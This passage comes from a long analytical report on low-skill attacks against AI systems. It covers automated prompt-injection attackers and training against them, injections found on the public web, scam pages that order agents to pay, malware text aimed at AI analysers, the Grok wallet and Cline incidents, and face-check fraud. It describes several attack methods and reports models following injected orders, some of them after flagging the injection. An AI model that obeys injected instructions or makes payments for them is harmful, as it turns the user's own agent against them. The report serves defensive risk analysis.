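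Criminals may already be working on tools that would spare beginners these difficulties. Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (13 August 2026) that they were developing software for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. This trade-press report doesn't establish that the software works or that anyone has used it successfully, and sellers of criminal software have an incentive to exaggerate. The research still makes the report plausible, because a working loop needs little more than a language model, a test account and a few hundred lines of code.

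### Training a model against its attacker

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to improve its own products. It used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, and had used earlier versions of GPT-Red to help train several previous models.

The results vary by test and are most lopsided for direct injections, in which the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. Only 0.05% of the direct injections that GPT-Red wrote succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of the new model. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a set of attacks that imitate the model's reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

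Indirect injections were harder to stop. In the scenarios from Dziemian's contest, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is a share of scenarios, not attempts. OpenAI also reran the human contestants' attacks and none worked, so a beginner who copied them would have failed.

The hardest tests used material that OpenAI had kept out of training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and saved the stronger half for testing. It also held back whole sets of tasks, including all those involving coding agents. On these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks.

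A model can also become harder to attack by refusing more work. For example, an agent that never opens emails can't be tricked by one. OpenAI checked for this and found that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities had not declined.

These figures come from OpenAI's own tests, and as TechRepublic points out, they measure attempts in a test environment rather than the chance of a real break-in. That chance may be lower, because OpenAI switched off the other safeguards that a finished product would have. But it may be higher against an attacker whose methods differ from GPT-Red's, because OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train GPT-5.6 and to run most of the tests.

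### More attacks, weaker agent

In November 2026, He and colleagues reported a case in which training on a larger collection of AI-written attacks produced a weaker agent.

They ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith looked far better. It hijacked the model at least once in 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer managed 33.39% and 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had met. They repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama-8B, and with a second training method, in which the agent learns to imitate recorded examples of good behaviour. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, that the most successful of the three attacks hijacked:

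| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's collection did worse in three of the four comparisons, but this evidence is limited. For Llama-8B, the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 attacks and 1,671), so those comparisons barely test the effect of having more attacks. For Qwen3-4B, the larger collection did much worse under one training method and slightly better under the other. The 40 tasks were also not typical. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, explains that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. The experiment gives good reason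 to doubt that a bigger collection is always better, but it doesn't show that more attacks usually do harm or that training on them is worse than no training.

He and colleagues think that PISmith had found a few tricks that worked and used them over and over. Both attackers get an extra reward for variety, but the software measures variety in the wording. RL-Hammer's developers had noticed it earning this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI had met the same difficulty earlier. They wrote in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that automated attackers tended to produce either varied attacks or successful ones, and rarely both. GPT-Red also settled on a narrow set of tricks in early trials with a single defender, and OpenAI added more defenders so that no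 one trick would beat them all.

To test their explanation, He and colleagues compared attacks by strategy rather than wording. They had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A mathematical procedure then reduced thousands of descriptions to a short list of basic strategies, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished. A language model rated how well this list explained attacks from an unrelated source, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker keeps finding new strategies, the rating should rise as its collection of attacks grows. For RL-Hammer, the rating levelled off at about 0.20 with Qwen3-4B and 0.35 with Llama-8B. For PISmith, it stopped rising early or fell.

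Their own system, PIPETTE, pays the attacker extra only when a successful attack uses a strategy that isn't yet on the list. Its ratings reached about 0.60 and 0.77. These ratings depend on a language model's judgement, but the agents trained on the attacks also did better in use. Attackers that revised their text over about 250 attempts hijacked at most four of the 40 tasks. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before. Imitation training on the older collections had cut Llama-8B's completion rate from about 40% to 15% or 16%, so any gain in safety would come mainly from the agent completing far fewer tasks. PIPETTE has so far faced only attackers that run on small models, and a stronger one might get further.

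## What attackers have been seen doing

Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from people who search web pages, take malware apart or prosecute fraud, because criminals don't publish their success rates. These people see different stages of an attack. An instruction hidden in a web page is an attempt, which succeeds if an agent obeys it and causes a loss if somebody then loses money or data. Researchers have found thousands of attempts to manipulate language models, but few confirmed successes and even fewer losses. The known cases of fraud against face checks are mostly successes, because cases become public through the courts or the police and hardly anyone records the failures.

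### Instructions on the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. The analysts first looked for familiar phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches were harmless, because people who write about prompt injection quote examples of it. The analysts then used Gemini to filter out passages that fit the page's subject, and people checked the rest.

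Much of the rest wasn't criminal either. Pranksters told AI assistants to change their tone. Some site owners asked for extra context in AI summaries, while others wanted assistants to recommend their business over its competitors. One site tried to keep agents away by sending them to a page that never finished loading. The analysts found only a few attempts to steal data, and the example they published was a site owner's experiment. Several pages contained commands for the reader's AI to delete all the files on the reader's computer, but the analysts thought such simple commands were unlikely to work.

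Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. The analysts judged the attackers' sophistication to be low. In particular, they saw little sign of anyone using the data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give the numbers that Google left out. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases. They rejected more than half of the 27,860 matches as tutorials, news articles and similar material. The remaining 12,075 injections were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387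 injections on 11,722 pages.

Just 54 templates account for 95% of these injections. The most common, a request for random numbers, occurs 3,504 times. Another template turned up on 1,018 of the study's 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites). One person or one piece of shared software may well be responsible for all 1,018, so the number of hosts is a poor guide to the number of people involved.

The authors of the texts were also rarely intruders. In the Common Crawl material, the site's own operator had supplied 81% of the injections. Another 18% were in content such as job advertisements that somebody had placed on a larger platform, and fewer than 2% were in users' comments. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the whole collection by apparent purpose, and some texts had more than one:

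| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the AI produce garbage | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job applicant | 1,521 | 139 |
| Make the AI run a harmful command | 157 | 24 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

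Many of these people are defending their own sites against software that copies content. Someone who hides a line in their online profile to spoil data collectors' output is using prompt injection, but their aims are very different from a thief's.

About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in the source code. Most of the others were in ordinary page elements, where the writer often hid them by matching the text's colour to the background or covering the text. When the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026, they could see only 236 of the injections.

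The texts also tend to stay in place. The researchers found year-old archive copies of 8,620 of the Common Crawl pages, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection. This fits site owners posting standing notices better than it fits short-lived scams. But the sample started from pages that were online in October 2025, so it could not include scam sites that had disappeared before then.

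Searching for known phrases finds crude injections more easily than clever ones. In Nasr's tests of 12 defences, many successful attacks looked like routine office instructions, which a list of suspicious phrases would probably miss. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound, and add that they couldn't detect injections in pictures and may have missed those in other languages. Google's judgement that sophistication was low likewise applies only to the injections its method could find.

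### What models did with these texts

To see whether the injections worked, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different ones at random and gave the pages containing them to 13 models. The models had to summarise each page, which they received in four formats. In 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6%), the model followed the injected text. The format mattered a good deal:

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Produced no usable answer |
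|---|---|---|
| Plain text only | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's full HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The server's complete response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Software that reduces a page to plain text removes the evidence that a sentence was hidden, so the model reads it like any other sentence. Small models followed 8% of injections in this format, the highest rate in the study. The low rates in the last two rows are a little misleading because many of those pages were too long for some of the models to process. The two closed models followed 5 injections in 800 runs. In six runs, a model warned that the page contained an injection but followed it anyway.

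Just over half of the injections in the collection were in HTTP headers, which are lines of technical information that a server sends before the page. This seems to be one of the least effective places to put them, because only the complete response includes the headers, and models almost never followed injections in that format.

These rates are low partly because the writers made little effort. Nearly all the texts just tell the model to drop its task, as GPT-Red did early in its training. The contestants in Dziemian's study could see an attack fail and rewrite it, but someone who puts a line into their own website usually never learns how an AI responded to it.

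The experiment doesn't show how an agent with tools would behave. A summariser that returns random numbers is a nuisance, but Khodayari and colleagues didn't test whether a model that obeyed would also buy something or send a file. They note that the rate could be higher or lower for other tasks.

### Pages that ask for money

Security companies have concentrated on the injections that look most criminal. They also sell protection against these attacks, which gives them a reason to make the danger sound large. In March 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, described 12 cases it had found on the web, as well as an advertisement it had first reported in December 2025.

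The advertisement was for "military glasses" and had a fake discount and invented customer comments. Some advertising platforms use language models to check advertisements for scams, and the page's code contained 24 hidden attempts to make such a model approve this one. The scammer tried text of zero size, white text on a white background, several languages, and text that the page assembled after it loaded, and labelled some of these methods in the code.

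In a heading, Unit 42 calls this case the first real-world "bypass" of an AI advertisement reviewer, but it also writes that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a reviewer in use. The scam page and the attempt were real, but it is unknown whether any platform's model approved the advertisement because of the hidden text.

Several of the 12 other pages were written to get money. One told agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, another to buy running shoes, and a third to sign the user up for a paid subscription. Unit 42 grades the severity of such texts by the action they call for, because it usually can't see whether they worked. A single line telling an AI to delete its database therefore counts as "critical", even if the site's owner wrote it as a joke.

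Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of Unit 42's cases by this method. Harmful commands of every kind make up about 1% of Khodayari's collection. The two groups evidently collected different sorts of pages, and Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages its percentages are based on. Its text and charts also disagree in places. For example, the share of attempts to get past content moderation is 9.5% in the text and 5.5% in the chart. The cases show what people have tried, but the percentages are a poor guide to how common each kind of attempt is.

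In early July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two more operations in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The first was a website that posed as documentation for a programming library. Its makers had filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a coding problem might find it. In hidden text, they told the agent that it could fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence, by card or in cryptocurrency. The page offered human visitors the same licence. The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for language models to rank it as the genuine site.

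Zscaler tested both sites with its own agent, running on 26 models. In the first test, the agent could make payments with no spending limit, but the money wasn't real. Four models paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Meta's Llama. On the imitation site, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each made one mistake, under different conditions. No model was fooled when it also had the address of the real DeBank.

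Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", though all of it took place in a test environment. The only sign of real money is a set of payments to the cryptocurrency account named on the first site. These were larger than the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams.

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public list of AI incidents with an AI-written summary, states that the campaigns resulted in "financial losses". Zscaler's own account doesn't support that claim, but anyone who counts losses from the list will include it.

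The companies' findings also overlap. The running-shoe page in Unit 42's report is on Zscaler's list too, in a group of ten sites that includes the fake library, so the two reports are partly about the same operator. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes findings from a third company, Forcepoint, which include a PayPal payment and a donation link through the payment service Stripe. Unit 42's cases include both, so these may be the same pages.

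Forcepoint's researchers thought that templates shared across several sites pointed to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found far more shared templates but wrote more cautiously that their data showed routine use but no coordination. Site owners who don't know one another can end up with the same text because published lines are easy to copy. According to Help Net Security, neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

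### Two injections that worked

The clearest loss so far from an attack on an agent involved cryptocurrency. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X. Bankrbot, another company's program, carries out cryptocurrency transactions for people who write to it there, and it had automatically set up a wallet for Grok's account. In May 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, an X user sent that wallet a digital membership token. He then asked Grok to translate a Morse code message and pass the result to Bankrbot. The message was an order to transfer three billion tokens of a minor cryptocurrency to a wallet he chose, and Bankrbot carried it out.

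BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* explains that the gift had unlocked the agent's ability to make transfers. Grok only had to translate a message and post it, which is ordinary for a chatbot. The serious mistake was that anything Grok posted could count as an order from the wallet's owner. The attacker needed to understand how the two services worked together, but he didn't need to know any machine learning, and he could have written the Morse code with a free translator.

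The size of the loss is unclear. The AI Incident Database valued the tokens at about $200,000 and BeInCrypto at about $150,000. Bankr's founder said that about 80% of the money had come back and the rest was in dispute, which would leave a loss of $30,000 to $40,000.

In the other case, the attacker used an injection to get into a software company's release process. The makers of Cline, an AI tool for programmers, used an AI agent to sort the problem reports ("issues") that anyone can file on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), somebody put an instruction in the title of an issue and the agent followed it. This gave the attacker a password-like token for publishing new versions of Cline on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages.

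On 17 February 2026 the attacker published a tampered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the user's computer. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, the tampered version was online for about eight hours and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. The number of compromised machines may be lower, since one person can download a package more than once. The download count also doesn't measure loss, because OpenClaw is a legitimate product that does no harm until somebody misuses it.

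Security researcher Adnan Khan had found the weakness earlier, tried to report it, and got no response. He published the details on 9 February. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a particular issue and considers whether somebody copied Khan's method from his post. If so, the attacker needed only enough skill to follow a published explanation of a weakness that had taken an expert to find.

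### Messages for AI malware analysts

Malware analysts now often give a suspicious program to a language model and ask what it does. *In the Wild* (Check Point Research, June 2025) describes a program written to mislead such a model. Its maker had named it Skynet, and an anonymous user in the Netherlands had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products. The program contained a passage telling any AI that read it to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and report that it had found no malware.

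It didn't work when Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both carried on with their analysis. The program also prepared resources that it never used and printed the data it collected on the victim's own screen, so it may have been a test or an unfinished part of something else.

Later that year Koi Security found a similar message in an npm package that imitated a popular tool for checking code. The message, addressed to an AI, claimed that the code was legitimate and had passed its tests. It had no function in the program, and Koi's scanner flagged the package because of it.

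By June 2026, some malware authors had switched from trying to make AI scanners call a file safe to trying to stop them from answering. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, examined a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages. The file began with a passage about weapons, meant to trigger the safety filters that AI companies use to block such text.

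This worked on some products. Cohen, of the security company JFrog, gave the file to several models in the ways people normally use them. Claude's filter blocked the analysis every time. Gemini's blocked it when a program sent the file, but not when Cohen used the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen on his own computer read to the end and identified the malware. In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the suspicious code before the filter replaced its answer with a refusal.

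Whether the trick lets malware through depends on how the scanner handles a refusal. If it treats a refusal as "nothing found", the file passes, but if it sends the file to a person or a conventional scanner, the malware's author gains nothing. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, similarly notes that ordinary detection methods still work on another sample from that month. Cohen tested models, not companies' finished scanners, so his results don't show that any victim was infected because of the passage.

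More capable attackers have also taken up the idea. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes spyware for Apple computers and attributes it with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The spyware contains 38 false system messages about expired sessions, full disks and failed operations. The messages imitate the format an analysis tool might use to pass information to its model, and are meant to get the model to stop by making it appear that something has gone wrong.

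SentinelLABS reports no test of whether the 38 messages work. At publication, none of the conventional scanners on VirusTotal that inspect a file without running it detected the program, but those scanners don't act on messages in a file, so the messages can't be the reason. The case does show that a group with serious aims thought the messages were worth including, a year after Skynet's single clumsy paragraph.

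### Animated photographs

The largest sum in any of these cases comes from a fraud that began in 2018. Chinese companies need official invoices to account for their taxes, and the tax authority's online platform used face recognition to check who was requesting them. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that two people in Shanghai got past this check by buying high-resolution photographs and personal details on a black market, then using an app to turn each photograph into a video of the face nodding, blinking and opening its mouth. They then registered a shell company and sold false invoices to its clients.

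The fraudsters still had to get the video into the platform's face check, which expected live pictures from a phone's camera. They used a specially prepared phone that didn't start its camera during the check and supplied the finished video instead. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) studies face checks of this kind, in which a phone controlled by the user takes the pictures and a trusted server controlled by the company examines them.

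The attack therefore combined an ordinary security weakness with an adversarial input. The photographs showed the right people, so the part of the system that compares faces was in a sense correct. The system failed by accepting an animated picture as a living person. The fraudsters computed no gradients and did not need to know anything about the model's parameters for either step.

The false invoices had a total face value of 500 million yuan, or about $76 million. The South China Morning Post does not report how much the two people earned or how much tax the state lost. Zhu's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* reports, citing the district's prosecutors, that both defendants were sent to prison and fined up to 70,000 yuan.

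Other people turned the method into a service. BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* describes a man whose customers gave him photographs of other people, which he made into videos that could unlock those people's bank and payment accounts. He also sold photographs matched to identity-card numbers for 15 to 20 yuan each, or two to three dollars. In another case in the AI Incident Database, police from Hangzhou investigated a group that had used such videos to break into accounts and sell the personal data, reportedly earning 200,000 yuan. The police arrested four suspects in three provinces.

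A court in Changsha recently sentenced a university student who had bought software for his attacks instead of developing the skill himself. According to Internet Info Agency's *College Student Sentenced for Illegally Buying AI Tech to Steal $7,000* (2026), he got the face-animation software from an illegal website and advertised his services to fraud gangs in chat groups. The gangs sent him their victims' details, and he made the face-animation videos and reset the victims' payment passwords. The thefts came to about $7,000 in four months. Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo* reports that he was sentenced to 22 months in prison and fined 3,000 yuan.

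The student only had to run a program and find customers to get past the face check. He didn't find the weakness, write the software or steal the personal data himself. These cases don't show how often face checks work, because banks have no reason to announce the animated photographs they reject, and the police hear mainly about the ones that got through.

Pictures that people alter by hand to pass a content filter leave much less evidence. When someone crops or partly covers a forbidden picture and a social network's filter lets it through, the network may hold the only record, and there is often no victim with a financial loss to report. The blurred and cropped logos on the phishing pages of July 2022 are alterations of the same kind, and outsiders know of them only because a security company opened its records.

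### Attacks that leave no public trace

Common Crawl doesn't copy pages that require a login or sites whose owners ask not to be copied, which excludes most of what people post on Facebook, LinkedIn and X. Google knew of injections on social media and left them for a separate study. The attack on Grok happened on X, so a search of Common Crawl would probably have missed the one prompt injection with a known price.

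Private mail is a larger gap. The EchoLeak attack needed one email to one employee, so there was no public page to scan. The company that runs the mailbox could look for such messages, but an outside researcher can't. A website can also show an injection only to visitors that look like a particular company's agent, and an innocent page to everyone else. Khodayari and colleagues note that Common Crawl would have received the innocent page from such a site.

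Attackers who choose their victims carefully have the most reason to use these channels. Security companies normally learn about an attack from their customers' traffic or from an uploaded file, and a message written for one accountant's assistant may never appear in either. The public evidence is therefore best for attackers who are careless or target many victims at once, so the typical attacker looks less skilled than the most dangerous ones probably are.

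Losses can go unreported even when the victim has all the information. If a company's agent sends out a confidential file, the only sign of it may be a line in a log that nobody reads. If an agent pays $3 for a developer licence during a long programming task, its owner may see the charge on his statement and assume that he needed the licence.

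## How low-skill attacks change the risk, and which defences raise the skill needed

With so many losses unrecorded, nobody can simply add up the damage that adversarial inputs do. A defender can still make a rough estimate by multiplying four numbers:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × harm per success

Suppose 10 experts and 10,000 novices each attack the same kind of system 20 times. If experts succeed 50% of the time and novices 0.5%, the experts succeed 10 × 20 × 0.5 = 100 times and the novices 10,000 × 20 × 0.005 = 1,000 times. The novices cause ten times as many incidents, but the experts can still do more harm because they choose their victims and know what to take. If each expert success does 50 units of harm and each novice success does one, the experts do 5,000 units of harm and the novices 1,000.

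Experts and novices would do equal harm in total if each successful expert attack did ten times as much harm as a successful novice attack. This ratio is probably the hardest of the numbers to determine, because careful attackers leave the fewest records.

### What copying, automation and agents change

The example can also show what happens when attacks become easier. Each row below changes one factor and leaves the others as they were:

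| Change | Factor that moves | Novices' harm | Experts' harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Novices copy an expert's attack | Their success rate, from 0.5% to 5% | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Everyone automates | Attempts, from 20 to 200 each | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Agents get more permissions | Harm per success, five times higher | 5,000 | 25,000 |

Only copying changes the balance between the groups here, because the experts already had the attack, but in practice automation can change it too. Software that reads the target's replies and revises the attack raises both a novice's success rate and his number of attempts, and it may attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. As more companies use agents, there are also more targets to attract them. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of cyberattacks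 in general, but probably not to change attackers' goals much.

These factors affect one another, so multiplying all the changes together would overstate the risk. If 10,000 people send the same text, the defender gets 10,000 samples to learn from, and the success rate falls. A thief who automates many attempts also can't take more from a bank account than it holds.

The mix of attackers also affects which defence is worth buying. In the original example, the total harm is 6,000. A filter that stops 99% of the novices' successes but only 5% of the experts' would reduce it to 4,760. Halving the harm per success, by limiting what a fooled agent can reach, would reduce it to 3,000. Once copying has raised the novices' harm to 10,000 and the total to 15,000, the filter becomes the better choice. It would reduce the total to 4,850, compared with 7,500 from halving the harm per success.

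### Whom to defend against

Apruzzese and colleagues want every threat model to include costs for both attacker and defender. A system's designer would judge how likely an attack is by comparing its cost with the attacker's gain. The designer would multiply that likelihood by the damage to estimate the risk, and add a defence only if the risk justifies its cost. Of the 88 research papers they reviewed, 27% never mentioned cost, and those that measured it often left out people's time and expertise. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating these from the time it takes to write the attack's code, though they admit this measure is imperfect.

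Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies shouldn't build robust models, which are models that attackers can't easily fool. Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing.

Their argument rests on a short calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets other inputs wrong. If all errors cost the same, and training costs nothing, the robust model is worth having when

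z < A × p

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, A × p is 0.95%, so the robust version must be at least 94.05% accurate.

Magika's accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when researchers trained it to resist small changes. By this rule, the training would be worthwhile only if attacks made up more than 2% of files. But if missing an attack did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold would fall to about 0.02%, or one file in 5,000. Raff and colleagues accept that the harm can differ this much. A bank, for example, may recover money it lent by mistake, but probably not money that a fraudster has moved abroad.

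A company can estimate p by having people carefully check a random sample of the model's decisions, which Raff and colleagues recommend in any case. If 300 checks turn up no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of inputs. It would need about 15,000 checks with no attacks found to be equally confident that the rate is below one in 5,000. Both figures assume that the checkers recognise the attacks they see. The estimate may go out of date quickly, because attackers who discover that a model is easy to fool will send it more attacks.

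Raff and colleagues make an exception for Cylance's antivirus product, which two researchers fooled with text from a computer game. They consider robust training one of the few workable defences for it, because anyone could buy the product and reverse-engineer it.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, object that researchers test the model in isolation and ignore the system around it. They discuss a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who makes a series of harmless-looking requests to hide the one he wants. The attack assumes that he has the detector's parameters and that, even in the partial-knowledge version, he knows about 24,700 of the hospital's access requests in a week. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that a physician who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week,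 would observe 140 requests in that time. He would need the IT department's help to learn the rest, and with that help he could bypass the detector altogether. The survey by Grosse and colleagues supports this objection.

Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, say that a defence must be tested against the strongest attacker who can adapt to it. They gave their attacks a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. They don't count a defence as secure just because breaking it takes a cluster of graphics cards a whole day. Cryptography also relies on attacks needing a lot of computing power, but there the attacker would need more than any existing technology can provide. Athalye and colleagues made a similar point about image classifiers in 2018, when they wrote that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than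 one that takes one second.

Those extra nine seconds can still matter to an attacker. A spammer who needs a different disguise for each of a million messages would need 116 days on one computer instead of 12, though an attacker who needs only one message would hardly notice the delay. The defence can be broken, as Athalye and colleagues argue, but the delay still affects who will bother to attack, as Apruzzese and colleagues argue.

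The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, because they are answering different questions. A developer who certifies that a defence stops prompt injection is claiming that it stops every attack within some stated limits, so one working attack refutes the claim, regardless of who found it or how long it took. A company that forecasts its losses needs to know how many people are likely to use that attack and what they would gain. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, as long as companies can give priority to more common threats.

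The questions are connected, however, because other people can reuse an attack that an expert finds. If the expert spends 200 hours on a jailbreak and 10,000 people copy it, the discovery took 72 seconds of work per user. A forecast of attacks that assumes each user needs the full 200 hours will be far too low. A worst-case test is a good warning of what beginners may soon be able to do with attacks that anyone can paste, but a weaker one for attacks that require someone to compute new changes for each photograph.

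The objection that attacks assume unrealistic access also applies less to language models than to hospital software. Nasr and colleagues' search typically needed 13 queries against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, and anyone with an account can send that many.

### Breaking in the ordinary way

An attacker who wants a company's files may not need to fool a model, because AI has also made ordinary intrusion easier. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test on a simulated company network that the institute had secured well, without deliberately leaving a way in. In April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a smaller, weakly defended network. AISI says it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

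OpenAI's two newest large models did much better on the harder network, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models worked without human help and built or repaired their own tools when needed. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

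A real attacker would face obstacles that the test left out. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. OpenAI's safeguards against malicious use, which an ordinary customer has to get past, were also switched off. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports limits on real software and hardware, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the most difficult group.

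Downloadable models have no provider to enforce safeguards, but in AISI's internal tests in 2025 they were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyberattacks. AISI later measured smaller gaps, but cautioned that these gaps didn't predict whether downloadable models would match the latest jumps in ability.

Evidence from real attacks has also begun to appear. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives no figures for the rise but reports that the attackers use agent software that security testers originally built for themselves, often with cheap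 downloadable models. The software searches thoroughly, learns from its failures and costs little to run.

According to the NCSC, the software exploits no new weaknesses, and standard security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks the agency has seen. The software is also noisy, which makes it easy to detect, at least until somebody builds a stealthier version. The models that reached real systems during safety tests last summer also mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

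Many companies can therefore probably reduce the risk most cheaply by installing updates and removing forgotten access keys before paying for a more robust model. But these measures won't stop an attacker from emailing instructions to an agent that is supposed to read email. A company with an exposed key and no agents should expect ordinary intruders, but prompt injection is the bigger threat if the network is well run and an agent reads messages from strangers.

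### Private and retrained models

Evtimov and colleagues suggest designing systems so that a small effort by the defender forces a much larger effort from the attacker. Keeping a model's parameters private can do this, because the attacker can no longer use an exact copy to compute changes to the input. Raff and colleagues cite tests in realistic conditions where attackers with incomplete knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with complete knowledge.

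Keeping the model secret mainly stops people who can download a model and run published code but can't train a good substitute. Stopping better-equipped attackers requires a stronger measure, such as the secret key that Google added to Gmail's copy of Magika. Neither measure noticeably affects users, but they hinder outside researchers, who can no longer examine the model in use, and developers who want to publish their models. Secrecy also does little against an attacker who works by querying the model or simply writes a persuasive email.

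Retraining a model limits how long an attack remains useful. Raff and colleagues say that even retraining every three months can help, since the attacker must build and use an attack before the model changes. Retraining works best against people who can only copy existing attacks. GPT-5.6, for example, resisted all the old attacks from a public contest but not all of GPT-Red's new ones.

Retraining a malware detector can make it miss old malware that it used to catch, so its owner should keep the old signatures and test each new version of the detector on old attacks.

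### Fewer queries

Many black-box attacks depend on seeing how the target responds to queries. With a limit of 100 queries a day on one account, the score-based attack by Ilyas and colleagues would take 116 days at its median of 11,550 queries. The same limit would delay Square Attack by only about two days, since it needed fewer than 200 queries on average.

Limiting the number of attempts only partly protects language models. Cutting attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 from a hundred to ten lowered the attack success rate from 63% to 33.6%. Getting it below 5% would have required allowing only one attempt, which is impractical for a chatbot.

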